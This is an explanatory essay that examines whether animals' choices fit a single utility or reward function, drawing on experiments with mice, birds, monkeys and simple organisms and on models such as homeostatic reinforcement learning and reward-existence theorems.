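Richman and colleagues kept 15 mice short of both food and water and tested them in 22 sessions. A bar held each mouse's head still in front of two equally accessible spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. A "Go" odour meant that both rewards were available, and the mouse received whichever it licked for first, while a "No-Go" odour meant that neither was. Each reward was about five millionths of a litre, so a mouse made hundreds of choices before it was full.

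The mice took the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched, which fits none of the three rules. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their last choice between 91% and 93% of the time. The lengths of these runs fitted a process in which each choice has the same chance, about 6%, of ending the run. That gives an average run of about 16 rewards, compared with two for a coin toss.

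The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more likely it was to choose water. But its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. The chance of repeating a choice generally stayed above 80%, even as the other need grew larger.

How much this tells us depends on how the experimenters measured need. Richman and colleagues defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the number of water rewards it later took before it was full, and defined hunger the same way, with food. This is a reasonable measure of how much the mouse still needed, but it is based on the mouse's own later choices. It may also differ from the signals in the mouse's brain at the time, since thirst circuits can respond to swallowing well before the water reaches the blood. A mouse that seems to ignore its larger need may therefore be following a momentary signal that the measure misses. Recording the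 sensory neurons for hunger and thirst throughout the session would check the measure independently.

The salt in the food could also be a problem, because a run of salty food might make the mouse thirsty enough to switch to water. Richman and colleagues added the salt so that eating would relieve thirst less. They found that longer runs of food rewards did not lead to longer runs of water rewards, so the salt probably does not explain the pattern.

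### The choice before the choice

If the exact level of need determined each switch, adding the same amount of thirst should have the same effect every time. Richman and colleagues tested this by using light to activate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ for ten seconds at a time, about every two minutes. Hungry mice that were taking food switched to water after some bursts and kept eating after others, and what they had collected just before the burst didn't explain the difference. The shift toward water lasted at least ten seconds after the light went off. This version of the experiment used only two mice and 69 bursts in total, so it is good evidence that the effect varies within an animal but reveals little about how animals differ.

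The researchers then looked for what kept the mice on one reward. They inserted four fine probes into the brains of seven mice and recorded hundreds of neurons at once, from the frontal cortex down to the hypothalamus and midbrain. They focused on the second before each odour, when a mouse could not know whether it was about to get a choice. About 20% of the recorded neurons already carried information about what the mouse would choose next. The researchers could predict the choice with high accuracy by using all the neurons together.

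Two results suggest that this activity was not just a trace of the last reward. It predicted the mouse's choice about as well after a No-Go trial, when the mouse had received nothing, as after a reward. The prediction also became less accurate just before a switch, whereas a trace of the last reward should have been as strong then as at any other time. Small movements of the face and body also predicted the choice, but less well than the neurons did.

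Richman and colleagues summarise the activity as a position along a "goal dimension", a line from the average pattern before food choices to the average pattern before water choices. This one number predicts what the mouse will do. A position near the water end means that the mouse is likely to drink, but does not measure how valuable water is, so the number should not be treated as the single signal in the first of the four claims about having one objective. An analyst can draw such a line between any two sets of brain activity that differ, so the line's existence doesn't show that the brain uses it to decide.

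In another experiment, the researchers activated the thirst neurons while both spouts were out of reach and no odour was present. On average, brain activity moved towards the water end of the line and then slowly drifted back, although some bursts of stimulation had no visible effect. This shows that thirst can change the goal state without any drinking. To show that the goal state causes the choice, experimenters would have to shift it directly without changing hunger or thirst.

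### A drifting state on a changing landscape

To explain both the long runs and the unpredictable switches, Richman and colleagues borrowed equations that physicists use for particles jostled by molecules. Their model represents the goal state as a ball on a landscape with three wells: one for food, one for water and one for all other needs. The model works in four steps.

1. Hunger sets the depth of the food well and thirst sets the depth of the water well.
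2. The ball rolls towards the bottom of a well while random nudges push it in every direction.
3. When the Go odour arrives, the ball's position determines whether the mouse eats, drinks or does nothing.
4. Each reward makes the matching well shallower after a delay. Once both wells are shallow, the ball tends to settle in the well for other needs, and the mouse stops responding.

For a short time Δt, the ball's position x changes as follows:

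x(t + Δt) = x(t) − g × ∇U × Δt + n × √Δt × ξ

Here ∇U is the slope of the landscape at the ball's position, ξ is a random nudge, and g and n set the strengths of the slope and the noise. The ball switches wells at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−B/n²), where B is the height it must climb to leave its well. If B/n² falls from 4 to 3, switches become about 2.7 times as frequent. The mouse's needs therefore affect how long a run is likely to last without determining exactly when it ends. With too much noise the mouse would switch spouts too often, and with too little it would stay at one spout long after the other need had become urgent.

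In the model, Buridan's ass nearly always has a goal before anyone offers it a choice, because the ball is rarely between wells. If the donkey has to wait, the ball has more time to move to another well, so the donkey is more likely to switch goals even though its needs are the same. The mice were also more likely to switch between food and water after a longer gap between choices.

Richman and colleagues fitted only three numbers to the mice's choices: g, n and a weight for hunger and thirst relative to other needs. They did not fit the model to the neural recordings, so it is impressive that it also reproduced features of those recordings, such as the loss of predictive power just before a switch. The match with the artificial-thirst experiment is weaker evidence because they multiplied g by 3.3 to improve the fit, though they report broadly similar results without this change.

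They also compared the drifting-ball model with one in which an outside push causes every switch, and found that the first fitted the recordings better. But they gave every push the same strength, and they acknowledge that pushes of varying strength would make the two models harder to tell apart. The probes sampled only a small part of the brain, so a region they didn't record from could be sending such pushes. Betley adds in The Transmitter that the drifting-ball model leaves out immediate threats and pain.

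### Could a switching cost explain the long runs?

The long runs could fit a single objective if changing spouts takes time or effort, because the mouse would then have reason to do it rarely. Otherwise, we might expect a mouse maximising a fixed function of hunger and thirst to change spouts as soon as the other need became larger, and the long runs would look like evidence against a single objective.

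In an example with invented numbers, a mouse lacks two units of food and two of water, and each reward supplies one unit. We calculate its remaining discomfort after each of the four rewards and add up the results. We do this first by counting the missing units, and then by squaring each shortage, so that lacking two units of food is worse than lacking one unit each of food and water.

| Order of rewards | Discomfort (units) | Discomfort (squares) | Switches |
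|---|---|---|---|
| Food, food, water, water | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Food, water, water, food | 6 | 8 | 2 |

If discomfort is just the number of missing units, long runs are as good as any other order. If large shortages are especially bad, mixing the rewards is better unless the penalty for each switch is more than 2, in which case long runs are better. Liqun Luo, one of the study's senior authors, points out in Stanford University's *Survival drives* that the mice satisfy both needs in the long run. Their persistence may therefore have done them very little harm, and it doesn't by itself refute the claim that they were maximising something.

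Having to travel farther can make animals switch between options less often. In an experiment summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, pigeons changed keys less often when they had to walk down a longer alley to do so. But for the mice with fixed heads, the spouts were equally close, and switching only meant licking in a different direction. Richman and colleagues also tested six freely moving mice that had to cross the middle of a chamber between pressing a lever and collecting each reward. These mice repeatedly passed a point equally far from the food and water levers, yet they still took about ten rewards of the same kind in a row on average.

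Equal distance doesn't make switching free, because the mouse may have to redirect its attention or prepare a different movement. We can estimate how large this hidden cost would need to be. Suppose the mouse compares its options with some random error of typical size τ, and switching costs c. When its needs are equal, a standard model of noisy choice gives:

chance of repeating = 1 / (1 + e^(−c/τ))

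A 92% chance of repeating requires a switching penalty of about 2.4τ, and an 80% chance requires a net advantage for staying of about 1.4τ. The mice generally stayed above 80% even as the other need grew larger, so that imbalance usually offset less than half of the supposed penalty. A penalty this large is surprising for moving the tongue a few millimetres, so it is unlikely to be purely physical.

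A constant penalty for switching also fails to explain why the mice switched more after longer gaps, since it would deter switching just as much after fifteen seconds as after five. The penalty would have to fade while the mouse waited, which is possible, because preparation for one movement might wear off. But unless experimenters can measure the fading penalty in some other way, it is just another description of the pattern.

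One experiment could test whether a switching cost or a drifting goal state explains the long runs of the same choice. After a mouse with balanced hunger and thirst chooses food, a sound would signal that it can choose freely on the next trial but will be offered only water on the one after. Either choice requires exactly one switch by the end of the water-only trial, so a switching cost gives the mouse no reason to stay with food. If that cost explains the long runs, the mouse should choose food only about half the time on the free trial. If its goal state drifts regardless of what comes later, it should still choose food about 90% of the time.

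The sound might also make the mouse think of water and so shift its goal state directly. As a control, a different sound could announce a free drop of water from a third tube, which would bring water to mind without requiring a switch between spouts. The experimenters would also need to confirm that the mice understood the original sound, for instance by checking whether they licked the water spout sooner on the trials it predicted. A mouse that can't plan two trials ahead might stay with food even if switching carries a penalty.

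## Testing choices for consistency with one utility function

An observer can test whether an animal's choices fit a utility function without knowing anything about its brain. A utility function gives each option one number, and an animal that follows it always takes the option with the higher number. This rules out some combinations of choices, so experimenters offer an animal many choices and look for combinations that don't fit any assignment of numbers.

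### Transitivity

The simplest inconsistent combination of preferences is a cycle, in which an animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An animal with one utility function that prefers A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. Real animals rarely take the same option every time, so experimenters usually say that an animal prefers whichever option it takes more than half the time.

Gray jays failed this test in a forest in Ontario. Each of 12 wild jays could hop into either of two wire tubes to fetch raisins, which it then hid in the trees. The deeper the raisins lay, the more dangerous the trip presumably seemed to the bird. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options, with these average results:

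| Shallower option | Deeper option | Chose the shallower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 2 raisins at 42 cm | 71% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 82% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm | 3 raisins at 56 cm | 48% |

All 12 jays usually took one raisin over two, and two over three. They should therefore have usually taken one over three, but none showed a significant preference for one. A jay would choose this way if it followed a simple rule of going deeper into a tube only for at least two more raisins. A bird following this rule compares the options with each other without giving any of them its own value.

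Other cycles may be noise. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (Yamada, 2017), six marmosets chose between every pair of five foods at three levels of hunger. Cycles made up 15.8% of the possible sets of three choices when the monkeys were full and 5.4% when they were hungry. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. The monkeys' rankings of the foods did not change detectably, so hunger seems to have made them follow much the same ranking more reliably. This is modest evidence from only six animals, but it suggests that a well-fed animal can look inconsistent just because the outcome matters less to it.

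Yamada cites a rate of 4% for people in an earlier study. Some human cycles don't look like noise, though. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* (2023) describes work by Butler and Pogrebna on a paradox that three gambles can illustrate. Each amount is equally likely:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

All three gambles pay 5 on average. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations of payoffs, and the same is true of B against C and C against A. Someone who always takes the gamble that is more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that the cycles in their experiments came from intransitive preferences, not from errors in acting on transitive ones.

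### Adding an inferior option

A diner who prefers fish to steak should not switch to steak on learning that the menu also has a bad salad. Economists call this condition independence from irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom for gambles. For animals that don't always make the same choice from the same options, experimenters often test a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option must not make the animal choose any existing option more often.

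People break this rule when the new option is a well-designed decoy. Suppose one beer is better and another is cheaper. Adding a third beer that is slightly worse than the better one, and no cheaper, tends to make the better one more popular. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) notes that researchers have found this effect with beer, batteries and baked beans, including in real shops.

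They then tested it on 16 wild hummingbirds. One artificial flower held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution and another held 45 microlitres of 30% solution. The decoy, with 10 microlitres of 35% solution, was worse than the first flower in both respects, so a bird that chose as people do would have picked the first flower more often once the decoy appeared. Seven birds violated regularity, but six of them did so by choosing the second flower more often. This is evidence against the birds giving each flower a fixed value, but it doesn't support the idea that decoys affect birds and shoppers in the same way.

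Decoys also affect organisms with very simple nervous systems or none. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested slime moulds, which have no neurons. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds became much more likely to choose a food they already favoured after the researchers added a third food that they liked least. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports that *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm, preferred one odour to another by about two to one. When the researchers added a third odour that attracted only about 10% of the worms, the preference reversed to about two to one for the second odour. The study traces such effects to single sensory neurons, so the third odour may have changed what the worms could smell rather than how much they wanted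 each option.

### Did the decoy make the animal hungrier?

An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, which can change its bodily state. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that such changes can make a consistent animal look irrational. If a decoy supplies less food than the other options, an animal that keeps sampling it ends up hungrier.

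They tested this in a three-part experiment with starlings that chose between a large meal after a long wait and a small meal after a short wait. Over a whole session, one decoy would leave the birds with more food than the other.

1. The researchers used no decoys, but gave the birds extra food to imitate the intake that each decoy would cause. The birds preferred the large meal more strongly when their intake was lower.
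2. Six birds trained with the decoys and got no extra food. Their preferences shifted in the same direction, though the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).
3. Six other birds trained with the decoys and got extra food that made up for the difference in intake. The researchers found no shift.

Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect of the decoys themselves. But the researchers produced the shift by changing food intake alone and removed it by equalising intake. This is much better evidence that hunger caused the shift than pointing out that the birds might have been hungry.

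Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger could explain the hummingbirds' choices too. The decoy flowers supplied 59.5 joules per second, compared with 81.9 and 92.0 for the other two, and the birds chose decoys about 20% of the time. If their other visits were evenly split, the decoys would have reduced their average rate by roughly 6%, from about 87 to 81.5 joules per second. A hungrier bird has more reason to choose the richest flower, as most of the seven birds did. The explanation is plausible, but the drop is small, and the birds could have made up for it by feeding more often.

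Their explanation of another experiment on jays looks weaker. Jays that had collected about 25 raisins were more willing to go deep into a tube for a large reward than jays that had collected about 62. Schuck-Paim and colleagues propose that the birds with smaller stores had more to gain from the risk. But in a later experiment, jays whose stores the researchers had increased tended to take more risks for food. Hunger can explain a shift in either direction unless a researcher predicts the direction in advance. Schuck-Paim and colleagues warn that the direction of such effects is hard to predict, and they don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency.

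*Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (2013) describes an experiment in which seven starlings chose between two signals that both meant a ten-second wait for food. One signal had been the faster option in the setting where the birds learned about it, and the other had been the slower option in a different setting. The birds chose the signal that had been the faster option about 70% of the time. Hunger at the moment of choice can't explain this preference, because each bird faced both signals at once, in the same bodily state, so something it had learned earlier must have made the difference.

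An option can also matter because it is evidence of what may happen next. Suppose a forager can eat a seed worth 2 units now or wait. It normally eats the seed. Then it sees a nut worth 6 units, guarded by a rival that has a 50% chance of leaving in the next minute. Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the animal should wait. The nut has changed the animal's choice between eating the seed and waiting, even though the animal can't have the nut yet. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence from irrelevant alternatives, because options may soon vanish or reappear.

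Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, report the first evidence that an unavailable option can change the choices of free-ranging animals. They suggest that the animals use mental shortcuts that usually serve them well. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* reports that mice also responded to food they could not get, and proposes that this may be an evolved response to missed opportunities. To separate a useful response from a simple bias, researchers could vary how often the unavailable food later becomes available. A forager that uses the food as information should stop responding to it after learning that it never becomes available.

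### Choosing how much food and water to buy

In the third test, which comes from an economic theory called revealed preference, the experimenter varies the prices and the animal chooses the quantities. In a laboratory, the price of food could be the number of lever presses needed for each unit. Suppose an animal can make 10 presses in each session, and let (2, 4) mean two units of food and four of water.

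| Session | Food price | Water price | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

In the first session, the animal could have bought (4, 2) and spent the remaining two presses on food to get (6, 2), but it chose (2, 4). If more food is always better, (6, 2) has a higher utility than (4, 2), so (2, 4) must also have a higher utility than (4, 2). The same reasoning about the second session gives (4, 2) the higher utility, so no utility function of food and water alone is consistent with both choices.

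Now suppose that the animal was thirsty in the first session and hungry in the second. One function that includes its bodily state fits both sessions:

- when thirsty, U = food × water⁴
- when hungry, U = food⁴ × water

In the first session, (2, 4) scores 2 × 256 = 512 and (6, 2) scores 6 × 16 = 96. No other option available to the animal scores higher than (2, 4). The second session is the mirror image, so the contradiction disappears once bodily state is part of the outcome.

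Economists also measure how serious a contradiction is, using an index named after Sydney Afriat that is based on how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove it. A perfectly consistent animal scores 1. If we ignore the information about hunger and thirst, the animal in the example scores 0.8, because each budget would have to fall from 10 to 8.

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles*, applied these ideas to two rhesus monkeys. They offered pairs of bundles rather than setting prices. Each bundle contained set amounts of two drinks, such as blackcurrant and grape juice. They kept one bundle fixed and varied the other until the monkey chose each equally often. They repeated this to find 921 points of indifference in all, and used them to map curves joining bundles between which a monkey was indifferent.

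The monkeys' choices were very consistent. In the most demanding test of transitivity, they made the wrong choice in 0.4% to 8.5% of trials on average, and an adapted version of Afriat's index ranged from 0.83 to 1. Adding a third bundle did not change their preference between the first two. The researchers also used their curves to predict 228 new points of indifference, with average errors of 0.02 to 0.04 millilitres.

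After the monkeys had drunk 100 to 175 millilitres of grape juice, they would give up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. Their preferences were stable at a given level of satiety but changed as satiety changed, as would be expected if one utility function takes satiety as an input.

These results come from two monkeys with months of practice, and every option was a drink. They show that a monkey can weigh the amounts and tastes of two liquids consistently, but not that it weighs a drink against sex or safety as consistently, which an observer would need to know about an animal with many drives.

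### Choices between gambles

An animal could pass all these tests and still not maximise expected utility, because none of them requires it to weigh risks. Two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, continuity and independence, apply specifically to gambles.

The continuity axiom requires that a chooser be indifferent between a middling gamble and some mixture of a better and a worse one. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) tested for this point of indifference in monkeys, and their choices complied with the axiom.

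Independence is harder to satisfy. *Risky choice* (2022) tested three rhesus monkeys with thousands of choices, including pairs of the kind that produce the Allais paradox in people. The monkeys rarely reversed a preference outright, perhaps because they had so much experience with the gambles, but the strength of their preferences often changed when it should have stayed the same. A model in which the animal distorts probabilities explained their choices better than expected utility did. In its simplest form, such a model replaces each probability P with a distorted one, π(P):

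value of a gamble = Σ π(P(o)) × U(o)

People seem to behave similarly to monkeys. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) compared violations of independence in the two species and found broadly comparable choices.

The distorted-probability model still gives every gamble one number, so an animal that follows it can have transitive preferences, ignore decoys and decide everything on a single scale without maximising expected utility. Evidence that a brain has a common scale for its drives is therefore not evidence that the animal satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

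### When redescribing the outcome makes the test empty

Adding thirst to the description of the outcome removed a contradiction, but an observer can remove any contradiction this way. The jays' choices become consistent if "one raisin when the alternative is two" and "one raisin when the alternative is three" count as different outcomes. In the extreme case, the observer uses a utility function that ranks the animal's actual history above every other possible history. Such a function could also be written for a falling stone, and it predicts nothing.

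Forbidding redescription would be just as bad, because a change of context sometimes changes the option. In an example from Schuck-Paim and colleagues, a guest who likes apples may still take a mango when only one apple is left, because taking the last fruit is rude. We can test this explanation by checking whether she also leaves the last apple when she is alone and the fruit is hers. If she does, politeness is probably not the reason.

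An observer can allow explanations like this one, and still give the test a chance to fail, by following four rules:

1. Choose the state variables before looking at the choices, and measure them separately, for example by hours without food or the concentration of the blood. A measure of thirst based on how much the animal later drinks, as in the experiment on hungry and thirsty mice, would not qualify.
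2. Collect several choices in each state. If every choice has a state of its own, no two choices can contradict each other.
3. Fit the utility function to some of the choices and use it to predict others, preferably at new prices or with new combinations of options.
4. Compare the predictions with those of a rival model, such as one in which the strongest drive simply takes control.

The animal with 10 lever presses chose (2, 4) when it was thirsty and could have had (4, 2). To test whether thirst explains its contradictory choices, an experimenter can make it thirsty again and require as many presses per unit as in the second session, when (2, 4) took only 8. The formula for thirst predicts that the animal will choose one unit of food and eight of water. Another formula might predict different amounts, but choosing (4, 2) this time would contradict every utility function of food, water and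 thirst in which more is always better. If the animal reliably chooses (4, 2), thirst does not explain the original contradiction. An observer who then adds "being in the second session" to the list of states is no longer testing the theory.

An experiment on starlings shows how researchers can check a redescription. The birds accepted worse odds of getting food in exchange for a signal that told them early whether food was coming. Saying that they get utility from knowing would be uninformative. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015) argues more specifically that such signals are useful in the wild, where a bird can act on them, and that the birds do know the odds. To check the second point, the researchers let the birds choose between the signals themselves. Between 83% and 89% of the time, the birds chose the signal for good odds over one that meant a 50% chance of food.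 They chose the signal for poor odds only 4% to 6% of the time. This makes it unlikely that they had misjudged the odds, though it doesn't prove that they valued the information.

The four rules don't limit the number of state variables. Hunger, thirst and fear are reasonable inputs because an experimenter can measure them and recreate them in another animal. For the starlings that preferred one ten-second signal to another, the function seems to need part of their learning history as an input too. An experimenter can still test that by training new birds in the same two settings. But as the function requires more of an animal's past, fewer of the animal's choices repeat an earlier situation, and wrong predictions become harder to detect.

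## Writing many drives as one reward function

Tests of choice can show whether some utility function fits an animal's behaviour. A more direct approach is to write one reward function that includes all the drives and test its predictions. Byrnes thinks a brain must have something like this. A reader suggested to him that evolution had built separate value systems, such as an old one that rewards sugar and a later one that rewards social status, each with its own reward signal. Byrnes replied that a person deciding between the couch and the gym has to do one or the other, so the brain needs some way to weigh the considerations against each other. He wrote that a "singular reward signal" is one solution, and that he had heard of no other that made sense to him.

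Byrnes's simplest example is a bacterium that swims in a straight line, tumbles to face a random direction, and swims off again. He speculates that it might combine food, toxins and temperature into one measure of how well it is doing, and that changes in this measure set its chance of tumbling. He could not think of a way for it to seek food and avoid toxins without combining the two measurements, though he says he doesn't know much about bacteria.

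### Does one action require one reward?

A bacterium could manage without a combined measure of food and toxins. Suppose it tumbles whenever the toxin level is rising or the food level is falling, and otherwise keeps going. It will tend to move towards food and away from toxins. But it will tumble at any rise in toxins, however much food it is gaining, whereas if a single measure controlled its tumbling, a large enough gain in food would make up for a small rise in toxins.

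The rule fails when the food and the toxin come from the same place, because the bacterium then tumbles whether it swims towards the source or away from it. Giving toxins strict priority fixes this. The bacterium reacts to any change in the toxin level and follows food only when that level is steady, so it still needs no exchange rate between food and toxins.

Another possibility is to give each drive a veto, so that an animal accepts a change only if it leaves no drive less satisfied. With 3 units of food and 3 of water, written (3, 3), the animal would accept a change to (4, 3) but refuse a change to (5, 2), which has less water. If it started with (5, 2), it would refuse both of the other bundles because they have less food. The animal always does something definite, but no utility function over food and water fits its choices. If refusing to swap in either direction meant that two bundles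 were equally good, then (5, 2) would be exactly as good as both (3, 3) and (4, 3), although the animal prefers (4, 3) to (3, 3). *Selection processes for subagents* considers a related possibility, that human values resemble a "market of subagents" more than a single evaluator.

When a commenter pointed out that comparing plans requires an order among them but not necessarily numbers, Byrnes agreed, but said he could think of no useful scheme fundamentally different from a single number. This is a good practical reply, because a brain that cares about 20 kinds of benefit would need unwieldy separate rules for trading off all 190 pairs, whereas a common scale needs only 20 conversion rates. Byrnes also argues that a brain can't consider every possible thought, so it has to learn which ones are worth bringing up, and a thought's chance of coming up is a single number. That is true, but hunger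 could make thoughts about food more likely, and thirst could make thoughts about water more likely, without any circuit measuring the two benefits on a common scale.

Even if every choice comes down to one number, this supports only the first of the four claims about having one objective, that a single signal decides what to do at each moment. Having to act doesn't require the rule behind the number to stay the same. The drifting goal state that Richman and colleagues proposed for hungry and thirsty mice also produces a definite choice every time, without comparing the values of food and water.

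### Dividing time between drives

Byrnes argues that an agent with a single reward function need not devote itself entirely to one drive if each drive has diminishing returns. He gives the example of a reward equal to log(eating) + log(social status).

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide, and each term depends on the hours it spends.

- With the reward log(eating) + log(status), 5 hours of each gives 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22. Spending 9 hours on one and 1 on the other gives only 2.20, and spending none on either is infinitely bad. The best division is 5 and 5.
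- With the reward 2 × eating + status, every hour of eating earns 2 and every hour of socialising earns 1. The agent should eat for all 10 hours, which earns 20, compared with 15 for an even split.

If eating gets twice the weight in the first formula, 2 × log(eating) + log(status), the agent spends 6 hours 40 minutes on eating and still spends 3 hours 20 minutes on status. An animal that shares its day among several drives may therefore be maximising one reward.

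The logarithms have to apply to the day's totals, so the reward for another hour depends on the hours before it. The second hour of eating adds log(2) − log(1) = 0.69, and the sixth adds only 0.18. Animals have a record of their recent meals, because eating changes how hungry they are.

### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build a reward function from the body's needs. They treat the body's state as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity that the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature. Another point marks the ideal state, in which every quantity is at its set point. Drive, D, is the distance between the two points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

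D = (Σ |set point − current level|^n)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

The exponents n and m determine how distance is calculated, and n = m = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. If an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A unit of food reduces this to √(4 + 16) = 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. A unit of water reduces it to √(9 + 9) = 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. If the animal were not thirsty, the same unit of food would reduce its drive from 3 to 2, for a reward of 1.

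Thirst has almost halved the reward for food, although the formula has stayed the same. A single fixed function of the body's state would produce such shifting weights. An observer who recorded only the rewards might instead conclude that the animal had changed its priorities, or that a thirst system had taken over from a hunger system.

Keramati and Gutkin favour a version with n > m > 1 over straight-line distance. They find that the formula must meet this condition to reproduce four observations: animals value larger rewards more, value food more when they are hungrier, value it less when they have another pressing need, and avoid risk. The rewards below show why the condition is needed.

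| Exponents | Food, deficits of 3 food and 4 water | Water, same deficits | Food, deficit of 3 food only | Food, deficit of 1 food only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, m = 2 (straight line) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| n = 2, m = 1 (squared distance) | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 1.87 | 5.63 | 5 | 1 |

With straight-line distance, an animal that lacks only food gets the same reward from a unit of it whether it is very hungry or barely hungry. With squared distance hunger matters, but thirst has no effect on the reward for food. Only the last version has both effects. (Keramati and Gutkin describe n = m = 1 as straight-line distance, but with more than one need it gives the plain sum of the deficits.)

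As evidence for the effect of competing needs, Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. In the mating experiment by Burnett and colleagues, however, hungry male mice mated less only when there was food in the cage. A defender could reply that hunger made mating less rewarding, but that mating was still the best option in a cage without food. Measuring how hard hungry males will work to reach a female when there is no food would show whether hunger reduces the reward of mating.

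### Why the order of events matters

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that maximising this reward is the same as keeping the body close to its set points, as long as the animal discounts the future. For example, an animal might have two ways of getting from a drive of 5 to a drive of 0 in two steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

- Falling to 1 and then to 0 earns 4, then 1. The discounted total is 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9.
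- Falling to 4 and then to 0 earns 1, then 4. The discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

The first path spends less time far from the set point and earns more. Without discounting, both paths earn 5, as would any other path between the same two states. This includes one on which the animal nearly died, because the rewards for returning would cancel the penalties for moving away. For any path that ends at the set point, total discounted reward equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the total discounted drive along the way, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is below 1, maximizing total discounted reward therefore minimizes total discounted drive.

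This gives the model foresight, which Byrnes found missing from controllers that only correct present errors. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learns to do this because warming up before the ethanol arrives reduces the total deviation over the following day, so the learned value of responding to the cue reflects a need that doesn't exist yet.

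Keramati and Gutkin had to modify the basic formula to explain other results. In an experiment from 1969, thirsty animals would peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. Water delivered to the stomach relieves thirst just as well, so the animals should have pecked for it too if reward depended on the actual fall in drive. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make reward depend on an estimate of that fall, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth. To explain why people keep eating very tasty food when they are full, they add a term, T, which rewards such food regardless of need. In one version of the model, adding T has the same effect as raising the set point.

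Both changes are reasonable, but the second weakens the link between reward and bodily balance. A theory that can add a term for each result that doesn't fit also risks becoming impossible to disprove. The model does make predictions that could turn out wrong. If one event would improve an animal's bodily state and another would worsen it by the same amount, the animal should choose to have the good one first. If the food an animal earns for each lever press suddenly drops from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram, it should respond with a short burst of presses before settling at a new rate. An older kind of model, in which the animal presses whenever its level falls below the set point, predicts no burst.

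*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same idea to dopamine responses to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over longer periods. But hunger, thirst and salt appetite are the easy cases, because each regulates a bodily quantity. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards or the pleasure of novelty, and nobody has written all human drives as one formula.

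### When must a reward function exist?

Whether such a formula could exist is a mathematical question, and the theorem by Bowling and colleagues answers it for rewards that depend only on the latest step. They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(step, then history h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

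and the agent always prefers the higher expected u. The discount lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from one step to another. The reward is unique apart from its unit of measurement, and Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient method for computing it from the preferences.

The fifth axiom is about adding the same step before two different futures. Suppose future A has a utility of 10 and future B a utility of 4, and the step has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5. Adding the step gives 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for A and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 for B, so A's advantage falls from 6 to 3. The axiom requires a given step to multiply the difference between any two futures by the same factor, which lies between 0 and 1. A step can therefore shrink the difference or leave it unchanged, but cannot reverse the order of the two futures.

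The axiom also excludes some agents that dislike uncertain totals. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then takes an action that pays 0 or 1. It judges a policy by the average total minus a penalty for variance. If it always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it takes the 1 only after receiving 0, its total is always 1. When the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second policy is better, so the agent should turn down the 1 if it has already received one. A reward can produce this behaviour if it depends on a record of the first payment, but not if it depends only on the latest step.

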